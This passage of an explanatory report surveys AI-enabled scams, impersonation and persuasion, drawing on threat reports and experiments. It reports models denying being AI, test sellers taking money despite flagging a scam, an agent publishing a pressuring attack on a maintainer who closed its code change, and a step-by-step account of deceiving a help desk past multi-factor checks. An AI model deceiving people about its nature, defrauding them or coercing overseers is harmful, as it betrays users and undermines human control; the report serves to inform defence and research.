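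When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight, which can make people overconfident but does not explain why nearly all of them chose correctly. There must have been noticeable differences between the partners. Some participants had become suspicious during the week but accepted a simple excuse. Their main problem may have been that they lacked a reason to act on what they noticed.

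An ethics board approved the deception. Staff reviewed the chats twice a day for signs of distress, and participants could have their data deleted after learning the truth. The researchers have not released the agent's code.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) is the closest parallel from 2026, though it is not a replication. In the study, 492 German students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a supposed partner. The partner's answers were written in advance, either by real students or by PaLM 2, a Google model that was already old when the researchers used it in early 2024. When participants believed their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students on personal and emotional questions. The AI's answers revealed more about its invented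 characters' feelings and lives, which seems to explain the difference. Participants who thought their partner was an AI felt less close and wrote shorter answers, but still felt some closeness.

Both experiments found that a model can create closeness at least as well as an ordinary person with little or no practice. Kleinert and colleagues' larger sample makes this finding more reliable, but their participants had no live conversation and received no request, so the evidence that closeness to an AI leads people to do what it asks still comes from 22 people.

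### Whether the models refuse

A commercial model could in principle refuse to take part in such deception. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models a human persona and asked each, in several ways, whether it was an AI. None admitted it in any session.

Filters that screen messages did no better. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, covering the stages before anyone asks for money, and ran them through three widely used filters. One filter, Llama Guard 3, caught 97.6 percent of a comparison set of tax scams, which contain threats and demands. It flagged 2 percent of the romance conversations, each time because of an innocent message. A filter that examines one message at a time finds little to flag when the messages are friendly, such as a question about someone's day.

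Models differ more in their behavior when they have to ask for the money themselves. Squire, of the security company F-Secure, told ten current models to give away patio furniture online and get the buyer to pay a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam". Other copies of the same models played the buyers, who paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61 percent). Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which defeated the scam. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway.

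Buyers who insisted on identifying the seller paid in 21 percent of the conversations in which the model complied, compared with 87 to 92 percent for the other types of buyer. Some sellers persuaded even these buyers by inventing a name or phone number. Kimi K3 gave a made-up number in 16 such conversations, and the buyer paid in all of them. Asking for identification therefore helps only if the buyer checks it.

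These results show what models will do on request. They are a poor guide to what people would pay, because the buyers were programs instructed to want the furniture, and half of the successful scams were over by the seller's third turn. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also set models against each other, has the same weakness, because human targets have emotions and outside knowledge that a simulated victim lacks, and real scammers often wait much longer before asking for money.

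### What people still did in three scams

A scam that OpenAI named "Date Bait" very likely operated from Cambodia. It used social media to advertise a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging service Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT handled part of the conversation, alongside automated replies. A "mentor" then pressed the target to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment than the last.

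People therefore handled the stage that brought in the money, as Gressel and colleagues' insiders would have expected. Managers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to produce daily reports estimating how much they could take from each target. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures. The company thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people responded.

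The "False Witness" operation targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. Its operators, also very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers from at least six invented firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. A website linked to the scam imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers conducted the conversations themselves and used ChatGPT most often to translate messages or make them sound as if an American lawyer had written them. They also used it to produce false bar association cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Such agreements help a long deception continue, because a relative or friend hearing the story for the first time is the person most likely to end it. OpenAI says individual victims may have lost thousands of dollars, again judging by what the scammers wrote.

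Automation went furthest in a network of more than 20 dating apps that Anthropic traced to a studio in China. The apps claimed that all their members were human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas that talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They were there mainly to reassure users who wanted proof that a match existed. These workers often just tapped one of three replies that another model suggested.

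This scam made money without a senior specialist stepping in to ask for a large sum. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and bought more through the app, so the studio could profit from every conversation. Gressel and colleagues predict that people will keep control of the final stage of a scam. That may hold for frauds that depend on one big transfer, but a business that charges by the message can avoid that stage. Anthropic reports how many people the personas reached, but not how much those people spent.

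### Journalists, consultants and a cloned activist

The same methods can get information instead of money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "VAGue Focus", a network that probably operated from China and used X accounts posing as journalists and geopolitical analysts. The operators used ChatGPT to write the accounts' biographies and posts and to translate messages to potential sources. One of their fronts, a supposed consultancy in Turkey, was to offer $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy. They also used ChatGPT to translate offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website, and the operators seem to have had limited success getting replies.

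"Silver Lining Playbook", another operation that OpenAI links to China, used an invented Hong Kong consultancy. Its operators had ChatGPT write emails to US state officials and to policy analysts, flattering them about their experience and offering easy, well-paid advisory work. Each email was meant to move the recipient quickly to a video call, which a person would have had to conduct. One operator asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and could not tell whether the operators had sent the emails.

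In both operations, the model mainly supplied fluent English, and that does not seem to have been enough. Language help may matter more when the operator could not hold the conversation without it. Anthropic describes an operator who worked in Chinese, apparently knew no Arabic, and tried to recruit people in Syria with access to Uyghur units of the new Syrian army. Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked the messages for mistakes. It refused some requests, including one for fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. Anthropic mentions offers of payment for information but does not mention anyone accepting.

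Someone who impersonates a real person inherits trust that an invented consultant would have to earn. Anthropic found a network linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, that had an AI agent copy a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of this. The network sent more than 30 of them an invented news headline. It also analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. People remained in charge of the operation, with staff of the group's media outlets maintaining the agent's instructions and a committee approving content.

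Anthropic does not report how well the imitation worked, but Wellyanto and colleagues' experiment gives some idea. Their program imitated one researcher using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. His friends had to pick him out in ten-minute group chats. They chose the program over a mutual friend who was also pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and over the researcher himself in 7 of 20. With so few rounds, either result could be chance. Friends who recognized the program often said it overdid his habits, such as his emojis and catchphrases.

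The friends knew that someone in the chat was an impostor and could compare two candidates side by side, yet only 6 of 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI. The activist's contacts had no warning and no second candidate for comparison. However, public posts show less about how a man talks to his friends than a decade of private messages does, and an old friend can ask about something he never posted.

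### False identity, false claims and exploited attachment

These deceptions combine three possible sources of harm: the deceiver lies about who is speaking, makes other false claims (for example, that an investment exists), and exploits the target's affection. Kleinert and colleagues' experiment comes close to isolating the first. Participants thought they were exchanging personal details with another student, but a model wrote the answers. The student's life story was also invented, but it was part of the false identity, and nobody used the resulting closeness to get anything from the participants.

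The false identity seems to have done no serious harm, but it probably led participants to put in more effort than they would have if they had known they were talking to an AI. People who believed their partner was an AI wrote less. The deceived participants had at least agreed to take part in an experiment, whereas someone deceived on a dating app has not, and loses the chance to decide how much to confide in a machine.

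Users of the dating apps were paying for a chance to meet someone, which three-quarters of the profiles could not offer. The false identity was enough to make the payment a loss, even if the persona told no other lies. A pleasant conversation may be worth the same whoever writes it to someone who wants only conversation. Anthropic says the instructions behind the personas looked like those of an ordinary AI companion, and with an honest label the apps might have been a legitimate product.

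In False Witness, the false claims did more of the damage than emotional attachment did. Victims had to believe that a fee would recover their money, but they did not have to like the lawyer. When victims do become attached, a refund does not repair all the harm. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that many victims of romance scams find losing the relationship harder than losing the money. Losing the relationship can hurt even when nothing was stolen. After learning the truth, one participant in Gressel and colleagues' experiment wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers had limited the experiment to a week partly because of this risk.

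The false identity may have been the most dangerous part for the activist's contacts, even if the account's political opinions were sincere. The contacts were sharing their views with an acquaintance they trusted, while a group they had not chosen to confide in was keeping files on people in Iran, including those people's arrest histories.

A rule requiring AI to identify itself would deal with only some of these harms. If enforced, it would have exposed most of the dating app profiles. But the fake lawyers and consultants were people using a model to write and translate, and they could have truthfully said they were human.

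## Impersonation aimed at administrators and staff

Help desk staff are employed to help locked-out employees, so a caller who pretends to be one may need only a few minutes to succeed. A romance scammer spends weeks earning trust because the target has no reason to do a stranger a favour.

Administrators are valuable targets because they can change what a computer system accepts as proof of identity. Many large employers use single sign-on, in which one login opens email, shared files, customer records and payroll. They usually add multi-factor authentication, a second proof such as a code sent to the employee's phone. A help-desk worker can reset the password and register a new phone for the codes, so an attacker who deceives that worker can get past both checks and reach every system the login opens. Finance staff are targets because they can release payments. If they are tricked into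 releasing one, the bank still receives a genuine instruction from its customer.

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026*, compromised identities played a part in 83 percent of compromises, and attackers were moving from ordinary phishing to phone calls. Briefly's *Voice phishing skyrockets as smooth crims talk their way in* reports that attackers got in through voice phishing in 11 percent of attacks in 2025, through phishing without a live conversation in 6 percent, and through software flaws in 32 percent. The 83 percent is much higher than the 11 percent because attackers can also compromise an identity without talking to anyone, for instance by using a password from an old breach.

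### A call to the help desk

Suppose a caller tells a help desk that they are a finance manager who has lost their phone. At several points, someone or something takes the caller's identity for granted:

1. The worker's screen shows a number that belongs to the company, and the worker takes this as a sign that the caller does too. Callers can fake the number that appears.
2. The worker asks for a job title, a manager's name or a staff number. Correct answers prove only that the caller knows these facts. Commercial databases sell some of them, and earlier data breaches have exposed others.
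3. The worker would normally send a code to the manager's phone, but the caller has just explained why that won't work. The pretext removes the one real check and supplies the excuse for skipping it.
4. The worker resets the password and registers the caller's phone. The sign-in system accepts this without any check of its own, since the worker has the authority to do it.
5. The caller signs in, and every connected application accepts the login. An automatic email may warn the real manager about the new phone, but the caller can now open that mailbox and delete the warning.

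The caller never had to provide anything that only the real manager had, so every step depended on the worker's judgement in the first two minutes.

In *Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications*, Moussa Diallo (2025), a researcher at the sign-in company Okta, describes a group that had been deceiving help-desk staff for money since at least August 2025. The group aimed to take over employees' accounts and change data in payroll systems. Its targets included employers in education, manufacturing, retail and healthcare.

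Other attackers reverse the roles and phone employees while posing as the help desk. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one extortion group did this. The caller usually rang the employee's personal mobile, which the company's security tools don't cover, and announced a compulsory move to a safer way of signing in. The employee then typed a password and a code into a copy of the company's sign-in page. Within moments, the attackers entered both on the real page and registered their own device. Any security alert during the call seemed to be part of the upgrade. The attackers needed no software flaw, because the real page accepts a correct password and code from anyone.

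### How voice cloning and face replacement work

A voice-cloning program learns from recordings of many speakers how human voices differ. When it receives a sample of a new voice, it encodes as numbers the features that make that voice recognisable, such as pitch and resonance. A speech generator then uses the numbers to read out any text in that voice. In voice conversion, a related method, a person speaks and the software changes their voice while keeping the words and timing, which makes it easier to hold a conversation.

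A few seconds of recorded speech can be enough to make a rough copy of a voice, and longer, cleaner recordings usually give a better one. Executives and politicians often have hours of recorded speech publicly available. A live call also requires software fast enough to avoid suspicious pauses. Ordinary phone lines carry only part of the sound of a voice, which can hide flaws in the copy.

In live face replacement, an impostor sits in front of a camera while software finds the eyes, mouth and outline of the face in each frame. The software generates the target's face with the same expression and at the same angle, then blends it over the impostor's. It has to do this about 25 times a second, which requires a powerful graphics processor. It also needs pictures of the target from several angles. The impostor still needs a plausible voice, and their hair, build and background have to fit the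 target.

A cloned voice is useful only when the listener knows the real one. A help-desk worker at a large company has never spoken to most of its employees, and most employees could not name everyone in the IT department, so an attacker posing as an employee or IT staff needs only a confident voice. Cloning helps much more when the attacker poses as the chief executive and the person who answers has heard the chief executive speak.

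### What listeners can hear

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played real and cloned voices to volunteers. The volunteers thought a clone and the original voice were the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly identified AI voices as artificial about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

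People also doubt real voices. *Voice Clones Sound Realistic but Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners judged only 62 percent of genuine recordings to be human, compared with 58 percent of clones. A help desk that relied on its workers to detect clones by ear would therefore turn away many real employees, and would probably soon stop checking this way.

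Unlike an employee taking a routine call, the volunteers in both experiments knew that some voices might be fake. But they heard short clips of strangers, whereas a close colleague might notice a phrase the real person wouldn't use, and could ask a question that the impostor can't answer. The clones came from software that is now at least a year old, so listeners may do worse with today's clones.

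In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues tested an AI agent that holds the whole phone conversation. They built it from a publicly available speech recogniser, language model and speech generator. The 240 participants had agreed to take part in a study and played employees of an invented company, with invented confidential details to protect. About half gave the agent protected information. Explicit warnings about vishing reduced the share, but many participants still disclosed something.

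The participants had nothing of their own to lose, so half is probably too high an estimate for real employees. No human callers tried the same task, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI was better or worse than an experienced scammer. It does show that an automated caller could keep up a pretext by phone in 2024, when voice systems were slower and less natural than they are now.

### Incidents from 2024 to 2026

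The best-known video fraud took place in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing at first, but then joined a video call and saw the chief financial officer with several other colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million. Hong Kong police confirmed that the fraudsters had used AI and said that everyone else on the call was a fake made from existing footage. They also believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, so the call probably didn't involve live face replacement.

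No public account establishes that attackers used cloned voices against British retailers in the spring of 2025. Marks & Spencer's chairman told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that a third party was involved. The company expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. The Co-op lost the personal data of 6.5 million members, and Harrods restricted internet access after an attempted break-in. Press reports described people phoning help desks and posing as employees who needed new passwords, which a fluent English speaker with the right details could probably do without a cloned voice.

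In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were posing as senior US officials. They sent text messages and AI-generated voice messages, often to current or former officials and people who knew them, and tried to build rapport before getting into the recipients' personal accounts. The FBI stated as fact that the voice messages were AI-generated, but did not say how many people were deceived. A cloned voice works well in a voice message because the recipient may know how the official sounds and can't interrupt a recording to ask a question.

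Reports conflict about the calls to Wall Street firms in August 2026. Parmar, Burton and Natarajan (2026) report in *Major hedge funds targeted in wave of attempted cyberattacks* that attackers tried to get into Point72, Citadel, Millennium, Two Sigma and several private equity firms. Unnamed people familiar with the matter told them that the attack featured voice phishing, in which criminals use technology to mimic voices. InvestmentNews' *Point72, Citadel among hedge funds hit by AI vishing attacks* (2026) cites the same reporting but presents AI voice cloning as established. Two Sigma, the only one of the four hedge funds to comment publicly, mentioned voice phishing but not AI.

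The investigators who examined the attackers' equipment describe human callers. Google links the campaign to the group behind BlackFile, whose callers Larsen and colleagues had already described as hired. GuidePoint Security's *Bird Watching* also attributes the calls to this group, and adds that it recruited callers through underground channels and paid them for each login they captured. The callers worked from a console called Work Panel. Okta's *Behind the scenes of a vishing operation* explains that the console hid the captured passwords from them so that they could not steal from their employers. This precaution would make little sense if software made the calls. The attackers also posed as IT staff, and the employees had no particular voice in mind to compare with the caller's. The suspicion that these calls used AI voices therefore has little support.

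AI may have helped attackers prepare. iTnews' *Okta details 'Work Panel', a turnkey SaaS platform for vishing crews* reports Diallo's view that one person probably built the console with substantial help from AI. The console cuts the time needed to set up fake sites from hours to a few clicks. Vinod Paul, whose company sells security services to hedge funds, told Parmar and colleagues that attackers who could once target 50 organisations can now target 1,000. If his estimate is roughly right, automated preparation may explain more of the increase than artificial voices do.

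The group worked on a large scale. Paganini (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate IT Support to Breach Leading Financial Companies*, reports that Reuters found fake sign-in sites for more than 200 companies in five weeks. GuidePoint Security counted at least 83 organisations from its own list of sites, 40 percent of them hedge funds or other financial firms. A fake site shows that the attackers were interested in a company, but they may not have got in. Point72 told investors it had found no sign so far that client information was stolen, and Two Sigma saw no effect on its data or systems. GuidePoint traced over $8 million that other companies had paid into the group's Bitcoin wallets since April. The average payment was about $600,000, which suggests roughly 13 payments.

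Google researchers followed a separate group that attacked American law firms and other professional companies between January and May 2026. In *Seeking Counsel*, Reams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe how the group used voice phishing to get remote access to company computers. Parmar and colleagues note that, in some cases, people walked into offices posing as IT workers.

The strongest recent allegation of AI impersonation is in a US indictment from November 2026. Prosecutors accuse three men of working with others to imitate executives' voices and images with AI between 2024 and 2026, and of taking about $129 million. According to *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026), they allegedly posed as a chief executive or lawyer and asked lower-level employees for help with a confidential transaction. The alleged losses include $11.5 million from a British technology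 company, $5.2 million from a pet food company in Florida and nearly $5 million from a hospital in Missouri. The men were awaiting extradition, and no court had tested the evidence. If the prosecutors are right, the Arup method has worked many times, mostly for smaller sums.

### Counting attempts and losses

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, included a section on AI for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, the center received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, with losses of $20.877 billion, and 22,364 of those complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of losses.

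The $893 million counts what victims lost in cases where the complaint mentioned AI. It doesn't measure how much extra money AI enabled criminals to take, since some of the frauds would have succeeded without it. It also leaves out victims who never realised that a voice or a letter was artificial. The FBI thinks the figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But a few victims may have mistaken a good human mimic for AI.

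Most of that money has little to do with staff or administrators. iTnews attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment scams, which leaves about $261 million for every other kind of fraud. The closest category to the cases above is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, puts total losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, whether or not AI was involved. That figure leaves out most of the harm in a case like Marks & Spencer's, where the losses came from interrupted business rather than a fraudulent transfer.

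*Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a survey of security chiefs by Gartner, a research firm. In the previous year, 41 percent knew of a social engineering attempt involving an employee phone call, 36 percent knew of one in a video call, and 79 percent knew of at least one incident of email phishing or a related fraud. These figures count failed attempts the same as those that caused large losses. The headline attributes the calls to deepfakes, but a company without a recording to analyse can seldom prove that a voice was artificial.

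### An AI agent and a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent put public pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers act as administrators of such a library, deciding which changes reach everyone who installs the next version. According to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

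The account belonged to an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a program for letting language models act with little supervision. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, Shambaugh calls the agent's post a 1,100-word rant and says he thinks it was meant to shame him into accepting the code. The post contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology but left the post online.

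The agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator admitted telling the agent to keep a blog and to answer comments without asking first, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. According to the operator, the agent's personality file included the line "Don't stand down", an instruction to push back when necessary, and a description of the agent as a programming god. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone, and there was no sign of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

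Nobody has proved that the agent acted without orders. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg objected that outsiders can't know this unless they see the prompt. The operator could have invented the personality file, and had an obvious reason to play down their own part. Shambaugh obtained a log of the account's activity, which an earlier post on The Shamblog describes. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person probably didn't type all of that, but one short instruction from the operator would have left no trace in the log. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human pretended to be an AI. These estimates are a well-informed victim's guesses, but they fit the evidence.

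The agent did not impersonate an employee or gain access to anything, but the case belongs here because social engineering includes pressure as well as deception, and a maintainer's approval is a form of access. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He had recognised the account as an AI agent before the post appeared, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and he had time to write a public reply the same day. A volunteer who thought an angry human had written the post might have found it easier to accept a small change to the code.

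## How far conversation with AI changes minds

Researchers have to measure changes in political opinion by asking people what they think before and after someone tries to persuade them, because such changes leave no record comparable to a missing payment.

### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for the statement. The rest form a control group, which may chat with a model about a harmless subject instead. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the first group minus the average in the control group, in percentage points. If the first group ends at 60 and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points. People often give a slightly different answer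 the second time, and without a control group researchers could mistake that change for persuasion.

An effect of 9 points on an opinion scale is an average, so everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides, because someone who goes from 20 to 35 still disagrees. When an experiment counts people who sign a petition or back a proposal, a percentage point means one person in a hundred. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, an effect of 9 points is 0.36 standard deviations.

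### What makes a model more persuasive

People can change their views after reading a model's messages, without any conversation. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found this effect in three experiments with 4,829 participants, even on a polarised policy such as an assault weapons ban. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation with a model nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

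Much larger experiments, published in the journal Science in December 2025, did find that conversations were more persuasive than single messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more.

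Larger models were more persuasive, but only modestly. Training a model with ten times as much computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more. Two releases of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Many people had expected size to matter much more, which would have favoured whoever could afford the largest models.

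The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. They used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of freely downloadable models, but only about 0.6 points for models that companies had already trained heavily. According to the paper's July 2025 preprint, the method raised the effect of one downloadable model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore does not need a leading company's model and can avoid that company's safeguards.

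The wording of the instructions also made a difference. A model moved opinion by 8.3 points when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experiences, two methods that human campaigners use, both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

Tailoring arguments to the participant had little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Tailoring helps much more in phishing, where a personal detail makes the sender seem genuine, because an argument about taxes depends less on who makes it.

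*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) explains that political tailoring assumes different groups respond differently to the same message, which is disputed. The small gain from tailoring in the *Science* experiments, 0.43 points, suggests that most people respond to political arguments in much the same way. But even a model with no advance information could read what the participant wrote and answer it, so the gain measures only the value of knowing about someone beforehand, not whatever a model gains by adapting during the conversation.

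### Facts, falsehoods and omissions

The number of factual claims best explained why some models and instructions were more persuasive than others. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of claims as accurate overall, but the share was lower for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. Telling the more persuasive release of GPT-4o to focus on facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent.

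The inaccurate claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model instructed to produce many facts runs out of good ones. The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across all the conditions they tested.

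A model that can persuade with inaccurate claims may also be able to persuade people of something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A model then argued for or against the theory. GPT-4o, with its normal safeguards, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these two effects could be due to chance. The experiment had no control conversation, but earlier work with the same method found almost no change in belief when people discussed something else.

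GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting the theories when it was told to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, and still fell by 11.0 when it argued against one. It failed to promote the theory in 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to, often because the facts led it to argue the other way. The remaining effect is harder to prevent, because a model can select true facts that suggest a false conclusion and omit the context that would correct it. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the *Science* experiments, makes the same point about political arguments in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

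Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence, and the results differed greatly. Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories in most conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude raised belief the most, although only 41 percent of its claims were false, compared with 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier finding that a persuader gains little from lying more.

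Corrections worked well in these experiments. After learning that the model had misled them and discussing its false claims with a second model, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. However, the correction came within minutes from a program that had a record of what the first model had said, and people who come across a false claim in ordinary life seldom get such a correction.

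The participants were also more cautious about spreading a theory than about believing it. The share who said they would post publicly in favour of a theory fell by 24 points after a conversation against it. That share rose by no more than 9 points after a conversation in favour, whichever model was used, and chance could explain even the largest rise. The researchers measured only stated intentions because they did not want to put more conspiracy theories online.

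### Contests with skilled people

If the quantity of information matters most for persuasion, a model should have an advantage over even the best human persuader because it writes much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

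Three of the four experiments measured opinions on ten British policy positions. The human persuaders came from four groups:

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

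The tournament had 1,154 entrants. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

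No individual person did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially disagreed with a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person, depending on the human group.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their conversations had been persuasive, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54 percent more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points.

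The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to about the same length and speed as the debaters. Before that, the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. With the limits in place, the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

The limits cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less, but their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The AI therefore seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information, and per word it was no better than a very good debater.

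This does not prove that each fact changed minds on its merits. People may have taken a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one argument that mattered to a particular person. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

The result also depends on the debates being typed. The platform blocked copying and pasting, and the humans could not start a reply while waiting for the other person's message. At a speaking rate of roughly 150 words a minute, a debater could say 54 words in about 22 seconds. The AI's average reply would take about two minutes to read aloud, and few listeners would sit through several of those, so the AI would probably lose much of its advantage in quantity. Tone of voice and personal presence might also help or hurt it. The experiment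 also did not test people persuading someone who already knew and trusted them.

### Signatures and donations

Someone who has changed their mind may still do nothing about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

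The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies got the most signatures, at 23.7 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but they had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

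Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who did, which helps explain the difference. A campaign can therefore mobilise its own supporters without changing anyone's mind.

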